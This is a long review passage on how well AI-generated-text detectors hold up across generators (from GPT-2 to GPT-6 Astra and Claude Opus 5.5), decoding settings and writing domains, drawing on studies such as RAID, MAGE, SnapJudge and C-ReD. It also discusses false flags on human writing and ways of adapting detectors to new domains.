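A benchmark can also make a new detector look better than it is if the detector is compared only with weak ones. Shen and colleagues found that several recent papers introduced a benchmark together with a specialised detector, and compared it with OpenAI's 2019 detector, which they had not fine-tuned. On MIRAGE, the 2019 detector's AUROC is 0.51, no better than guessing, while MIRAGE's own detector, DetectAnyLLM, reaches 0.934. But when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa of the same size on the same 1,000 texts, it also reached 0.934, and a larger RoBERTa reached 0.963.

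The gap was wider on IntelLabs. Its specialised detector, Anchor, caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain RoBERTa caught all of them. Anchor had less to gain from the training data because it learns only a threshold for each generator, but RoBERTa also did better on the two generators that neither detector was trained on. FAID is a partial exception, since its detector kept a lead of about two points on familiar texts.

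Even a fine-tuned baseline can be weak if it was trained poorly. In the MAGE paper, RoBERTa-large averaged 84.6% over human and machine texts, and Longformer averaged 90.5%. When Shen and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa-large, it averaged 89.2%. This removes most of Longformer's lead and casts doubt on the idea that Longformer did better because it accepts longer texts.

By 2021, Uchendu and colleagues had already found that three existing detectors, used without further training, had average F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.60 on TuringBench, while fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models both reached 0.85. *MGTEVAL* (2026) describes a single program intended to make fair comparisons routine. It builds the dataset, trains or calibrates any of 26 detectors, and tests them all in the same way. On DetectRL-X, Wu and colleagues compared two ordinary fine-tuned classifiers with ten other detectors. The two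 classifiers ranked highest on the human-or-machine task, with average macro-F1 scores above 95%, while the best of the other detectors scored 80%.

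## Which generators are hardest to detect?

How well a detector works depends on which model wrote the text and on the settings that controlled how the model picked each token. RAID, a 2024 dataset, varied both. None of the 12 earlier datasets that Dugan and colleagues compared it with varied the settings. RAID's generators are now old, and later tests cover models up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

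### How RAID varied the generator

Dugan and colleagues collected almost 15,000 human documents from eight domains: news, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, books and film reviews. Eleven generators then wrote a counterpart to each document based on its title.

Five of the generators were base models, such as GPT-3 and the small open model Mistral-7B. Base models have only learned to continue existing text, so each was given an opening line as its prompt. The other six, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, were chat models, which are further trained to answer requests. Their prompts asked for a piece of text, such as an abstract for a paper with a given title. Mistral, MPT and Cohere appear in both versions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of chat training.

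Each generator also produced text under several decoding settings, which are rules for choosing a token from the probabilities. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token. In the soup example, it would continue "The soup" with "was hot." every time. That sentence has a total surprise of 6 bits, and Fast-DetectGPT scores it 1.56, compared with 0.87 for "The soup was cold." With sampling, the program draws tokens at random, so less likely words also appear.

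Either method can include a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared in the text, usually by dividing its raw score by a fixed number (1.2 in RAID) before converting scores to probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their raw scores are 10 and 9, which gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the first token has already appeared, its score falls to 8.33 and its probability to 34%. A detector's scoring model doesn't apply the penalty, so it still assigns the first token a probability of 73%, and the text scores as less predictable.

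Only the six open models supported this penalty, so they generated text under four settings, while the five commercial models used two. Together, the models generated 509,014 texts.

Dugan and colleagues ran 12 existing detectors on these texts without training any on RAID. Four were trained detectors, four relied on a language model's probabilities and four were commercial. Each detector used the same threshold for every generator, set to flag 5% of RAID's human texts, so any difference in its detection rate between generators comes from the machine texts alone.

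### Base models were harder to detect than chat models

The table gives the share of machine texts that five of the detectors caught, averaged over all domains and settings.

| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Mistral | Mistral Chat | MPT | MPT Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% | 70.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% |
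| GPTZero | 38.8% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 24.8% | 85.9% |
| Originality | 99.1% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 95.5% | 58.1% | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 | 96.3% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 41.6% |

The chat version of a model was easier to detect than the base version in 33 of 36 comparisons across 12 detectors and three pairs of models. The three exceptions all involve MPT.

Predictability partly explains why some generators are harder to detect. Human texts had an average perplexity of 9.1 when measured with the open model LLaMA 7B, compared with 7.7 for Mistral and 4.3 for Mistral Chat. MPT averaged 14.0 and MPT Chat 7.1, so the base model's texts were less predictable than human writing. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT look for predictable text and, as expected, both did worse on MPT than on any other generator.

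People who ask a model to write an essay mostly use chat models, so RAID's results for chat models should be more reassuring to a school than its overall averages.

### Decoding settings

Adding the repetition penalty cut the share of machine texts that detectors caught by up to 38 percentage points, with both greedy decoding and sampling. Detectors also did substantially better on greedy text than on sampled text. The table shows the best and worst results on news for the five detectors most accurate in that domain.

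| Detector | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 100% (GPT-4, greedy) | 0.1% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% (GPT-4, greedy) | 0% (MPT, sampling with penalty) |
| Originality | 100% (ChatGPT, sampling) | 14% (MPT, greedy with penalty) |
| RADAR | 100% (GPT-2, greedy) | 40.3% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on GPT-2 | 100% (GPT-2, greedy) | 6.7% (GPT-4, sampling) |

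The best and worst cases differ in both model and settings, so the penalty didn't cause the whole drop. Even so, if a detector catches every text in one column and none in the other, a buyer can't tell much about how well it will work.

The open models in RAID also look harder to detect than they would with ordinary settings, because half of each open model's texts had the penalty and none of the commercial models' texts did. Each open model also contributes twice as many texts as each commercial model, so it counts for more in the overall detection rate. Binoculars' rate of 79.6% would be 83.4% if every generator counted equally.

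A student who uses a chatbot's website normally can't change these settings. They matter more for text from people who run an open model themselves, and for researchers, who may choose a setting for convenience that then determines their results.

Dugan and colleagues also tested altered versions of the texts, and found that the alterations that reduced accuracy differed from one detector to another.

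### Familiar generators

A detector trained on one model's text can miss most of another's. In a comparison across five domains, one RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 caught at least 95.9% of GPT-2's texts in every domain but only 25% to 42% of GPT-4's.

GPTZero had nearly the opposite pattern, catching at least 84% of GPT-4's texts in each of those domains and no more than 46% of GPT-2's. GPTZero's training data are not public, but Dugan and colleagues think results like these reveal which generators a company trained its detector on. Training on newer models would make commercial sense, since customers in 2024 were far more likely to encounter text from ChatGPT than from GPT-2.

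However, a detector that is familiar with a generator may still miss its texts in some domains. RADAR, another trained detector, caught at least 96.9% of ChatGPT's texts in four of the five domains but only 0.4% of the film reviews ChatGPT wrote.

### GPT-5 and o4-mini differ from earlier GPT models

OpenAI's more recent models provide a cleaner test of generator shift because one company made them all. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, had seven of them write essays of about 500 words on two public topics from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each model wrote 200 essays per topic.

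Hao trained a separate detector for each model on 300 of its essays and 100 human ones. He then tested every detector on 100 new essays from every model, always with the same 100 human essays for comparison. The detectors received only GPT-2's perplexity for the whole essay and a summary of how perplexity varied from sentence to sentence.

Every detector did very well on essays from the model it was trained on. Detectors trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 or o3-mini also worked on essays from the other four, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. A detector trained on GPT-5 worked on o4-mini, and vice versa, but both did poorly on the five earlier models. Detectors trained on those earlier models also did poorly on GPT-5 and o4-mini.

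A detector trained on GPT-5's essays did well, so those essays must differ from human ones in a way that GPT-4's do not, rather than simply being more humanlike. One possibility is that they are less predictable than human writing, as text from one open OpenAI model was in Tang and colleagues' tests. A rule learned from GPT-4, that predictable essays are machine-written, would fail on such text. Hao's experiment doesn't show whether this happened with GPT-5. Training to reason before answering can't be the whole explanation, because o1 and o3-mini have that training and their essays still gave results like GPT-4's.

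Hao also trained one detector on essays from all seven models, and it detected each model's essays very well. But the evidence is limited to two essay topics and 100 human-written test essays.

### A detector that compares sentences

In *Relational Over-Regularization*, Park and Kim (2026) also found GPT-5 unusually hard to detect, using a quite different detector that measures how similar the sentences in a text are to each other. They argue that language models restate the topic at paragraph boundaries and reuse stock transitions, so a few pairs of neighbouring sentences are much more alike than the rest.

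These bursts raise the variance of the similarities. Suppose the similarities between neighbouring sentences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 in one text, and 0.65, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.65 in another. Both average 0.675, but the variance is about 0.017 in the first text and 0.0006 in the second. The detector treats each text as a graph, with sentences as points and links between those that are adjacent or similar. Each link records how far the similarity between its two sentences is above or below the text's average, and a neural network learns which patterns of links suggest machine-written text.

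Park and Kim trained the detector on four older benchmarks, including HC3 and M4. They then tested it on 500 human texts and 500 texts from each of three newer generators that were not in its training data.

| Generator | Accuracy | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators in the training data | 97.14% | 1.57% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 92.26% | 0.66% | 85.2% |
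| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.45% | 0.66% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.85% | 0.66% | 38.4% |

The detector's overall accuracy of 68.85% obscures how poorly it detected GPT-5 texts. It missed more than three in five of them, and these misses made up nearly all its errors because it almost never flagged a human text.

Park and Kim's explanation is that GPT-5's writing lacks the bursts. Its average variance was 0.0008, below the human average of 0.0011, while Gemini's was 0.0023. This explanation fits the results but may be incomplete, because CoCo, an earlier graph-based detector that does not use this measure, missed 44% of GPT-5's texts, compared with 10% of Claude's and 3% of Gemini's. The human average was more than 400 times higher than in any of the four training benchmarks. Sentences can't plausibly have become that much more varied, so the two sets of measurements probably aren't comparable.

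The results for some of the competing detectors also look unreliable. SeqXGPT's accuracy, for instance, fell from 93% to about 60%, but its false positive rate ranged from 32.5% to 42.7% depending on the generator, even though the human texts were the same in all three tests. If the detector and its threshold had stayed fixed, that rate would have been the same each time, as it was for Park and Kim's detector.

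### Fifteen generators judged by fifteen models

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, with general-purpose models as judges instead of dedicated detectors. They gave 1,000 prompts to 15 models released between 2023 and 2026, asking for plain prose, typically of 150 to 300 words. The same 15 models then judged all the resulting texts and 1,000 human-written ones from M4GT-Bench, producing 233,428 usable verdicts.

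Claude Opus 4.7's texts were the hardest to detect, with an average F1 of 64.1% across judges, and Llama 3.3 70B's were the easiest, with 74.0%. These averages include some very poor judges, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled almost everything as human and had an average F1 of 2.5%.

The order changes if we count only the eight judges from 2026. Their average scores were lowest on texts by GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 88% for both. They averaged 91% on Claude Opus 4.7, near the middle of the 2026 generators, so Claude's texts were mainly a problem for older judges. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98.9% on Claude's texts and did worst on its own texts, at 93.9%.

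That last result was not typical. Yuan and colleagues compared how well each of 15 judges did on its own texts and on texts by other models of the same period. Eight showed no significant difference, four did significantly better on their own texts, and three did significantly worse. A teacher therefore has no reason to expect that asking the suspected chatbot will work better than asking another model of similar quality.

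Texts by 2026 models were generally harder to detect. Judges from 2026 missed 13.4% of them, compared with 6.1% of texts by models from 2024 and 2025. The judge's age mattered far more, as judges from 2024 and 2025 missed 48.1% of the texts by 2026 models and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in scientific papers

*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) covers the newest generators in these studies, in a test on scientific writing. The researchers removed proofs and ordinary paragraphs, one at a time, from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2019 and 2021, then gave a model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. This is probably harder for a detector than an essay assignment, because the model has pages of human writing to imitate.

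Fifteen models wrote the main set of passages. Ten were open models, and the other five, labeled "earlier commercial models" in the table below, were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5 into three detectors. One processes LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas, another processes text extracted from a PDF, and the third, SnapJudge, processes a picture of the page. Readers rarely have a paper's LaTeX code, and extracting text from a PDF scrambles the formulas, whereas a picture preserves them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SnapJudge detected 91.8% of the earlier commercial models' proofs and 92.8% of their paragraphs. Binoculars, given the extracted text, detected about 0.1% of each.

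Huang and colleagues' detectors did not need mathematical errors to identify machine-written proofs. They caught most of the proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol judged correct, at a rate only a few percentage points lower than for those it judged incorrect.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out while Huang and colleagues were preparing the paper. They collected 100 proofs and 100 paragraphs from each model and tested their detectors at a stricter false positive rate of 0.005%. They then added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5 to the training data, about 1.5% of the total, and retrained the detectors. The table shows the share of machine passages caught before and after retraining. For Pangram 4, which they could not retrain, a passage counts as caught if Pangram labelled it "AI" or "mixed".

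| Passages | Detector | Earlier commercial models | GPT-6 Astra, before | GPT-6 Astra, after | Claude Opus 5.5, before | Claude Opus 5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | LaTeX | 82.4% | 39.5% | 78.9% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Proofs | Extracted text | 75.2% | 27.4% | 64.5% | 39.1% | 61.5% |
| Proofs | SnapJudge | 78.2% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 42.7% | 59.4% |
| Proofs | Pangram 4, extracted text | 32.4% | 10.8% | | 14.6% | |
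| Paragraphs | LaTeX | 90.7% | 46.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Paragraphs | Extracted text | 86.2% | 40.5% | 54.7% | 42.2% | 46.9% |
| Paragraphs | SnapJudge | 85.6% | 22.1% | 64.2% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Paragraphs | Pangram 4, extracted text | 69.4% | 21.1% | | 21.9% | |

The detection rates of all three of Huang and colleagues' detectors fell by roughly half or more on the new models. None flagged any human passages in this test, before or after retraining.

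Pangram 4 did somewhat better on paragraphs with the LaTeX code, but it still labelled at most a quarter of the new models' passages as AI or mixed, and no more than 12% as plain "AI". These rates may not hold for GPT-6 Astra's essays, because Pangram excluded mathematical prompts from its own evaluation of the detector. The test also doesn't cover the later Pangram 4.1. But unfamiliar subject matter can't explain why the detector's rate on paragraphs fell from 69.4% to about 21%, since the passages came from the same kind of paper. The margin of error with 100 passages is about 8 points either way, which is also far too small to explain the drop, so most of it must be due to the new generators.

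Pangram missed many of the earlier models' proofs partly because of its threshold. Its scores separated human and machine proofs better than its labels did. When Huang and colleagues chose a new threshold that flagged 0.1% of their human passages, Pangram caught 65.6% of the machine proofs in extracted text instead of 32.4%. They did not repeat this adjustment for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

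Such gaps also affect estimates of how many people use AI. Huang and colleagues ran their LaTeX detector on recent arXiv papers, and the share of computer science paragraphs it flagged rose to 47.6% in May 2026, then fell to 40.8% by August. Fewer authors may have used AI that summer, or more may have switched to models the detector misses.

### Ranking the losses

The table ranks changes of generator or settings by how much they reduced the share of machine texts that a detector caught.

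| Change | Detector | Caught before and after | Loss in points | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Chat to base Mistral | GPTZero | 95.6%, 28.9% | 67 | 5% |
| Earlier commercial models to GPT-6 Astra (paragraphs) | SnapJudge | 85.6%, 22.1% | 64 | 0.005% |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 | 96.3%, 33.8% | 63 | 5% |
| Earlier commercial models to Claude Opus 5.5 (paragraphs) | SnapJudge | 85.6%, 27.1% | 59 | 0.005% |
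| Familiar generators to GPT-5 | Park and Kim's | 95.9%, 38.4% | 57 | About 1% |
| Repetition penalty added | Several | Varies | Up to 38 | 5% |
| Familiar generators to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Park and Kim's | 95.9%, 79.5% | 16 | About 1% |
| Generators of 2024 and 2025 to those of 2026 | Eight models from 2026 as judges | 93.9%, 86.6% | 7 | 3.6% |
| One of 15 generators left out of training (proofs) | Smaller SnapJudge | 88.0%, 81.2% | 7 | 0.1% |

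The order is only approximate, because the tests used different kinds of writing and a strict threshold tends to make a loss look larger. With a strict threshold, more machine texts score just above the cutoff, so a small shift puts them below it. A gap of 5 points between two rows means little, though a gap of 40 probably reflects a real difference.

No company's models are consistently the hardest to detect. GPT-5's text was much harder for Park and Kim's detector to catch than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but for Yuan and colleagues' judges, Claude Opus 4.7 was harder on average than GPT-5.5. Huang and colleagues' SnapJudge detector caught fewer of GPT-6 Astra's proofs than Claude Opus 5.5's, while their LaTeX detector caught about the same share of both.

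The last row deserves suspicion because researchers often use this kind of test to predict how a detector will handle future models. Huang and colleagues ran the test on every earlier commercial model except GPT-4.1, leaving out one model at a time and training a smaller version of SnapJudge on the other 14 generators. On proofs, leaving out GPT-5.1 made almost no difference (94.4% without it and 94.3% with it), while leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the score by almost 12 points.

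One likely reason is that the training data still included other OpenAI models when GPT-5.1 was left out, but it had no second Gemini model. Leaving out o4-mini still led to a 9-point loss, so training on related models isn't always enough. The average loss over the four models was 7 points on proofs and 4 on paragraphs. On two genuinely new models, the full-size SnapJudge lost between 36 and 64 points. The stricter threshold accounts for some of the difference, but a school that had planned for a 7-point loss would still have badly underestimated the drop.

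### When new training data helps

A trained detector learns how the generators in its training data differ from people, and it may miss a new generator whose text differs in some other way. In Hao's test, perplexity contained enough information to recognise GPT-5's essays, but the detectors trained on earlier models had learned a rule that didn't work for GPT-5. A modest number of examples from the new generator can then improve detection greatly. Training on the 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra raised SnapJudge's detection rate on that model's proofs from 19.9% to 75.3%, close to its 78.2% on earlier commercial models.

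More training data can't help a detector if the feature it measures hardly differs between human text and the new generator's text. Park and Kim report that adding GPT-5's text to the training data improved detection of GPT-5 but did not fully solve the problem. Their measurements of one feature, the variance of sentence similarity, suggest why. For any value of this variance, the shares of human and GPT-5 texts that fall below it differ by at most 23.9 percentage points.

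This limits any rule that uses one threshold on the variance. The share of GPT-5 texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most 23.9 points, so at an FPR of 1% it could catch no more than 25% of GPT-5's texts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the maximum gap is 64.8 points. The full detector has other information about each sentence, which is presumably how it caught 38.4% of GPT-5's texts without training on them.

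This argument does not explain one of Huang and colleagues' results. Retraining raised SnapJudge's rate on Claude Opus 5.5's paragraphs from 27.1% to 60.4%, but raised the LaTeX detector's rate only from 41.5% to 42.0%. The LaTeX code produces the picture, so the code should contain at least as much evidence of who wrote the passage. Most of the detectors also improved less on Claude Opus 5.5's passages than on GPT-6 Astra's, even though Claude Opus 5.5 contributed three times as many new ones. Perhaps 1.5% of the training data was too little to change what the LaTeX detector had learned, or perhaps the result was partly chance, since Huang and colleagues retrained each detector only once.

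Examples of one version of a model may also be little use for detecting another. GPTZero detected 95.6% of Mistral Chat's texts but only 28.9% of base Mistral's, so a company that trains its detector on a new chatbot's ordinary replies can't assume it will detect the same model with unusual settings. Developers of zero-shot detectors such as Binoculars can only change the scoring model, the formula or the threshold.

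Collecting a new model's writing costs little. Huang and colleagues paid about $0.03 for each passage by the earlier commercial models, and at that price the 1,150 new passages would have cost around $35. Delay is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can collect a model's writing before its release. Pangram's update for GPT-5.4 came about two months after the model came out.

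## Which kinds of writing cause the most errors?

Domain shift can lead to false accusations as well as missed ghostwriting, because it changes the human texts as well as the machine ones.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar writing with their plain fine-tuned RoBERTa. It matched or beat the specialised detectors released with MIRAGE and with IntelLabs, the peer-review benchmark, and nearly matched the best detector on MAGE. On FAID's exam essays, a domain absent from the training data, it was 72.7% accurate, compared with 62.8% for FAID's own detector. Its errors on unfamiliar writing are therefore unlikely to be due to a weak design.

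### Moving a detector between benchmarks

Shen and colleagues trained four detectors, each on a different benchmark, and tested each detector on all four benchmarks. The table shows the share of machine texts each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human texts from the test benchmark. A detector that scored texts at random would also catch 1% of machine texts.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
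|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detector trained on peer reviews detected 99.9% of machine texts on its own benchmark but only 3.4% on MAGE, which is hardly better than chance. The detector trained on MAGE detected 52.9% of the machine-written peer reviews. Every detector trained on other data did badly on MAGE and much better on peer reviews, so detection rates depend on both how hard the target text is to classify and how much it differs from the training data.

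On FAID, choosing a detector by AUROC would have meant choosing the one that caught fewer machine texts at an FPR of 1%. The MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of machine texts at that FPR, while the peer-review detector had an AUROC of 0.785 and caught 34.0%. The MIRAGE detector's result fits the pattern described earlier, with about 8% of human texts scoring above almost every machine text. The peer-review detector scored a third of the machine texts above nearly all human ones but was much less reliable on the rest.

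Training on several benchmarks did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues pooled three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, after removing any training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. On MAGE, the best pooled detector had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.982 for the detector trained on MAGE. On FAID, the best pooled detector reached 0.828, below the 0.920 of the detector trained on MIRAGE alone.

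Detectors sometimes work well on datasets they weren't trained on. The MAGE detector caught an average of 89.6% of ChatGPT's answers across HC3's five English domains, more than it caught on MAGE itself. But HC3 partly resembles MAGE, which includes text from GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum that is also one of HC3's domains. HC3's human and machine answers also differ in obvious ways, such as length, which can make them easier to tell apart.

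### Leaving out one domain at a time

Shen and colleagues also left out one of MAGE's ten domains at a time, changing the domain but not the generators. Each test used up to 500 human and 500 machine texts.

The detector did worst on BBC news, where it caught only 27.4% of the machine-written versions at a false positive rate of 1%. The next hardest domain was ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories, at 37.4%. Reddit arguments were the easiest, at 86.6%. With 500 human texts, a 1% false positive rate means only five texts are wrongly flagged, so differences of a few points between domains mean little. The 59-point gap between BBC news and Reddit arguments is far too large to be chance.

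In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026), El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues ran a similar test on an extended MAGE and got a different order. They used a simple linear classifier with 284 measurable features of a text, such as parts of speech and variety of vocabulary. Leaving out BBC news lowered the classifier's macro-F1 only from 0.945 to 0.910, one of the smallest losses. The largest losses were 23 points on ROCStories, 21 on HellaSwag (short descriptions for testing common sense) and 20 on TLDR (another news collection).

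El Attar and colleagues' results on BBC news probably differ from Shen and colleagues' mostly because the detectors were different. BBC news seems to have been hard for RoBERTa in particular, rather than for any detector. El Attar and colleagues also kept only machine texts that continue a human opening, which may be easier to detect than news written from a headline. But texts written from headlines make up less than a fifth of MAGE's original BBC collection, too few to explain why Shen and colleagues' detector missed almost three quarters of the machine texts.

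### Confident errors on human writing

Shen and colleagues pooled the detector's scores from all ten rounds. Of 10,000 texts, 99.4% scored either below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of these high-confidence classifications were correct.

More than 95% of the errors among the confident verdicts were human texts flagged as machine-written. A 31% error rate on those verdicts comes to about 3,080 errors, and 3,019 of them were human texts that scored at least 0.95 for being machine-written. That is 60.4% of the 5,000 human texts, so a teacher who took a score of 0.95 as strong evidence would have accused most of the human writers.

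The average AUROC was nevertheless 0.934. AUROC measures how often a machine text scores higher than a human one, so a human text at 0.96 and a machine text at 0.999 count as a success even though a threshold of 0.5 flags both. The errors therefore arise partly because the threshold is far too low for the new domain and partly because the detector does confuse human and machine texts. When the threshold was reset to give an FPR of 1%, the detector caught only 59% of machine texts, down from 80% on familiar domains.

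The Longformer detector in *MAGE* wrongly flagged almost the same share (62%), so the cause isn't specific to RoBERTa. Both networks may have learned what human writing looks like in nine domains and classified anything else as machine-written, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Adapting to a new domain

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, model-agnostic meta-learning, prepares a detector to learn from a handful of examples. In each training round, the program makes three small adjustments to the detector using 10 human and 10 machine texts from one familiar domain. It then measures the adjusted detector's errors on other texts from that domain and changes the detector's starting settings to reduce them. After 2,000 rounds, it makes three adjustments using 10 labelled texts of each kind from the new domain. Only a set of added parameters changes, equal to about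 0.7% of the full model.

The second remedy combines the plain detector's score p with the adapted detector's score a:

combined score = w × p + (1 − w) × a

w = 2 × |p − 0.5|

The weight w is close to 1 when the plain detector is confident. Suppose the plain detector gives a human text and a machine text the same score, 0.96, so that w is 0.92. If the adapted detector scores them 0.2 and 0.9, the combined scores are 0.90 and 0.96. A threshold of 0.93 now separates the two texts.

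The table gives the share of machine texts caught at an FPR of 1% in each left-out domain.

| Domain left out | Plain | Adapted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit arguments | 86.6% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 69.2% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| Reddit explanations (ELI5) | 66.2% | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| News (TLDR) | 62.6% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| Common-sense descriptions (HellaSwag) | 60.2% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
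| Reddit stories | 55.2% | 73.8% | 83.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 50.8% | 54.8% | 62.4% |
| Five-sentence stories (ROCStories) | 37.4% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| BBC news (XSum) | 27.4% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Average | 58.8% | 62.5% | 69.0% |

The combination recovers roughly half of what the plain detector lost. Shen and colleagues write that it helped in all ten domains, but their figures show a small drop on Reddit explanations. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because they tried several ways of weighting the two scores and reported the one that did best on these same domains. Mixing the scores in fixed proportions never got above 63.6%.

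The combination also can't correct the confident false flags by itself. If the plain detector gives a text 0.95 or higher, the combined score is at least 0.855, whatever the adapted detector's score. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore still flag all 3,019 human texts. A school would have to raise the threshold to benefit, and setting it for an FPR of 1% takes hundreds of human texts from the new domain, so 10 would be too few.

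It is unclear how much the 10 examples contribute. Shen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 50 of each kind, found almost no difference, and concluded that the prepared starting point matters more than the examples. But they ran this check on HC3, where adaptation alone did slightly worse than the plain detector (86.0% against 89.6%), so there was no gain from adaptation to explain. The combined score on HC3 reached 92.1%.

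Ordinary further training worked better when there was enough labelled text. When Shen and colleagues continued training their FAID detector on the benchmark's validation set of exam essays, its accuracy on other exam essays rose from 72.7% to 91.5%.

Another option is to give the detector fewer features. On text from four new domains by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, El Attar and colleagues' classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.811 with all 284 features and 0.894 with only the three that measure vocabulary richness. This fits the Ghostbuster result, in which a small classifier held up better than RoBERTa on unfamiliar essays. However, some measures of vocabulary fall as a text gets longer, so differences in length may have helped the three-feature version.

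### Five kinds of Chinese writing

*C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark with five domains: news, film reviews, answers from a question-and-answer website, national college entrance exam essays, and academic papers. Nine models wrote the machine versions. Every text is a single plain paragraph, which removes many of the accidental formatting clues found in other benchmarks.

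Qing and colleagues held the generator fixed to isolate the effect of the domain. They trained each RoBERTa detector on one domain, with machine texts from either GPT-4o or Qwen2.5, and tested it on all five domains with machine texts from the same generator. The table averages these detectors' AUROCs over both generators and two sizes of RoBERTa. It also shows the average AUROC for 14 existing detectors that were not trained on C-ReD and were tested on text from all nine generators.

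| Test domain | Existing detectors | RoBERTa trained on the same domain | RoBERTa trained on another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Film reviews | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Exam essays | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Questions and answers | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Changing only the domain lowered the average AUROC from 0.97 to 0.87. Academic writing and news were the hardest for existing detectors, which Qing and colleagues attribute to the fluent, coherent prose that models produce in those domains. For RoBERTa detectors trained elsewhere, exam essays were the hardest, although existing detectors had found them fairly easy. (The academic average of 0.91 includes one detector that scored only 0.74 on its own training domain, probably because of a failed training run. The other three average 0.97.)

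The choice of training domain mattered even more. Detectors trained on film reviews had an average AUROC of 0.80 on the other four domains, while those trained on questions and answers averaged 0.93. Film reviews were the shortest texts and covered only 28 films, so detectors may have learned little from them that applied to other writing. In the worst case, a detector with a perfect AUROC on film reviews scored only 0.58 on news by the same generator.

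### One threshold for every domain

An AUROC doesn't show how well a detector works when its user has to keep one threshold. Mady, Reschke and Schuller tested this in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026). They trained detectors on HC3 Plus, which adds translations, summaries and paraphrases to HC3's questions and answers. They chose each detector's threshold on held-out HC3 Plus texts and kept it unchanged for the five English domains of M4.

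On familiar questions and answers, BERT and RoBERTa had balanced accuracies of 98.3% and 99.5%. The table shows their results on M4.

| M4 domain | BERT: human texts flagged | BERT: machine texts caught | RoBERTa: human texts flagged | RoBERTa: machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 84.7% | 51.6% | 89.3% |
| WikiHow | 6.6% | 68.1% | 49.2% | 79.3% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 72.4% | 46.1% | 93.8% |
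| Scientific abstracts | 41.5% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 49.8% | 0.7% | 79.3% |

RoBERTa and BERT had the same training data, but their errors were nearly opposite. RoBERTa wrongly flagged about half of the human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow and Reddit but none of the scientific abstracts. BERT wrongly flagged 41.5% of the abstracts and under 1% of the Reddit texts. On peer reviews, BERT flagged no human texts but missed half of the machine-written ones, the reverse of the problem Shen and colleagues found.

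Mady and colleagues tried to make the detectors more stable by adding 30 measured features, including readability, vocabulary and perplexity. A small network weights each feature separately for each text. This raised BERT's balanced accuracy on M4 from 79.6% to 81.9%, averaged over the domains.

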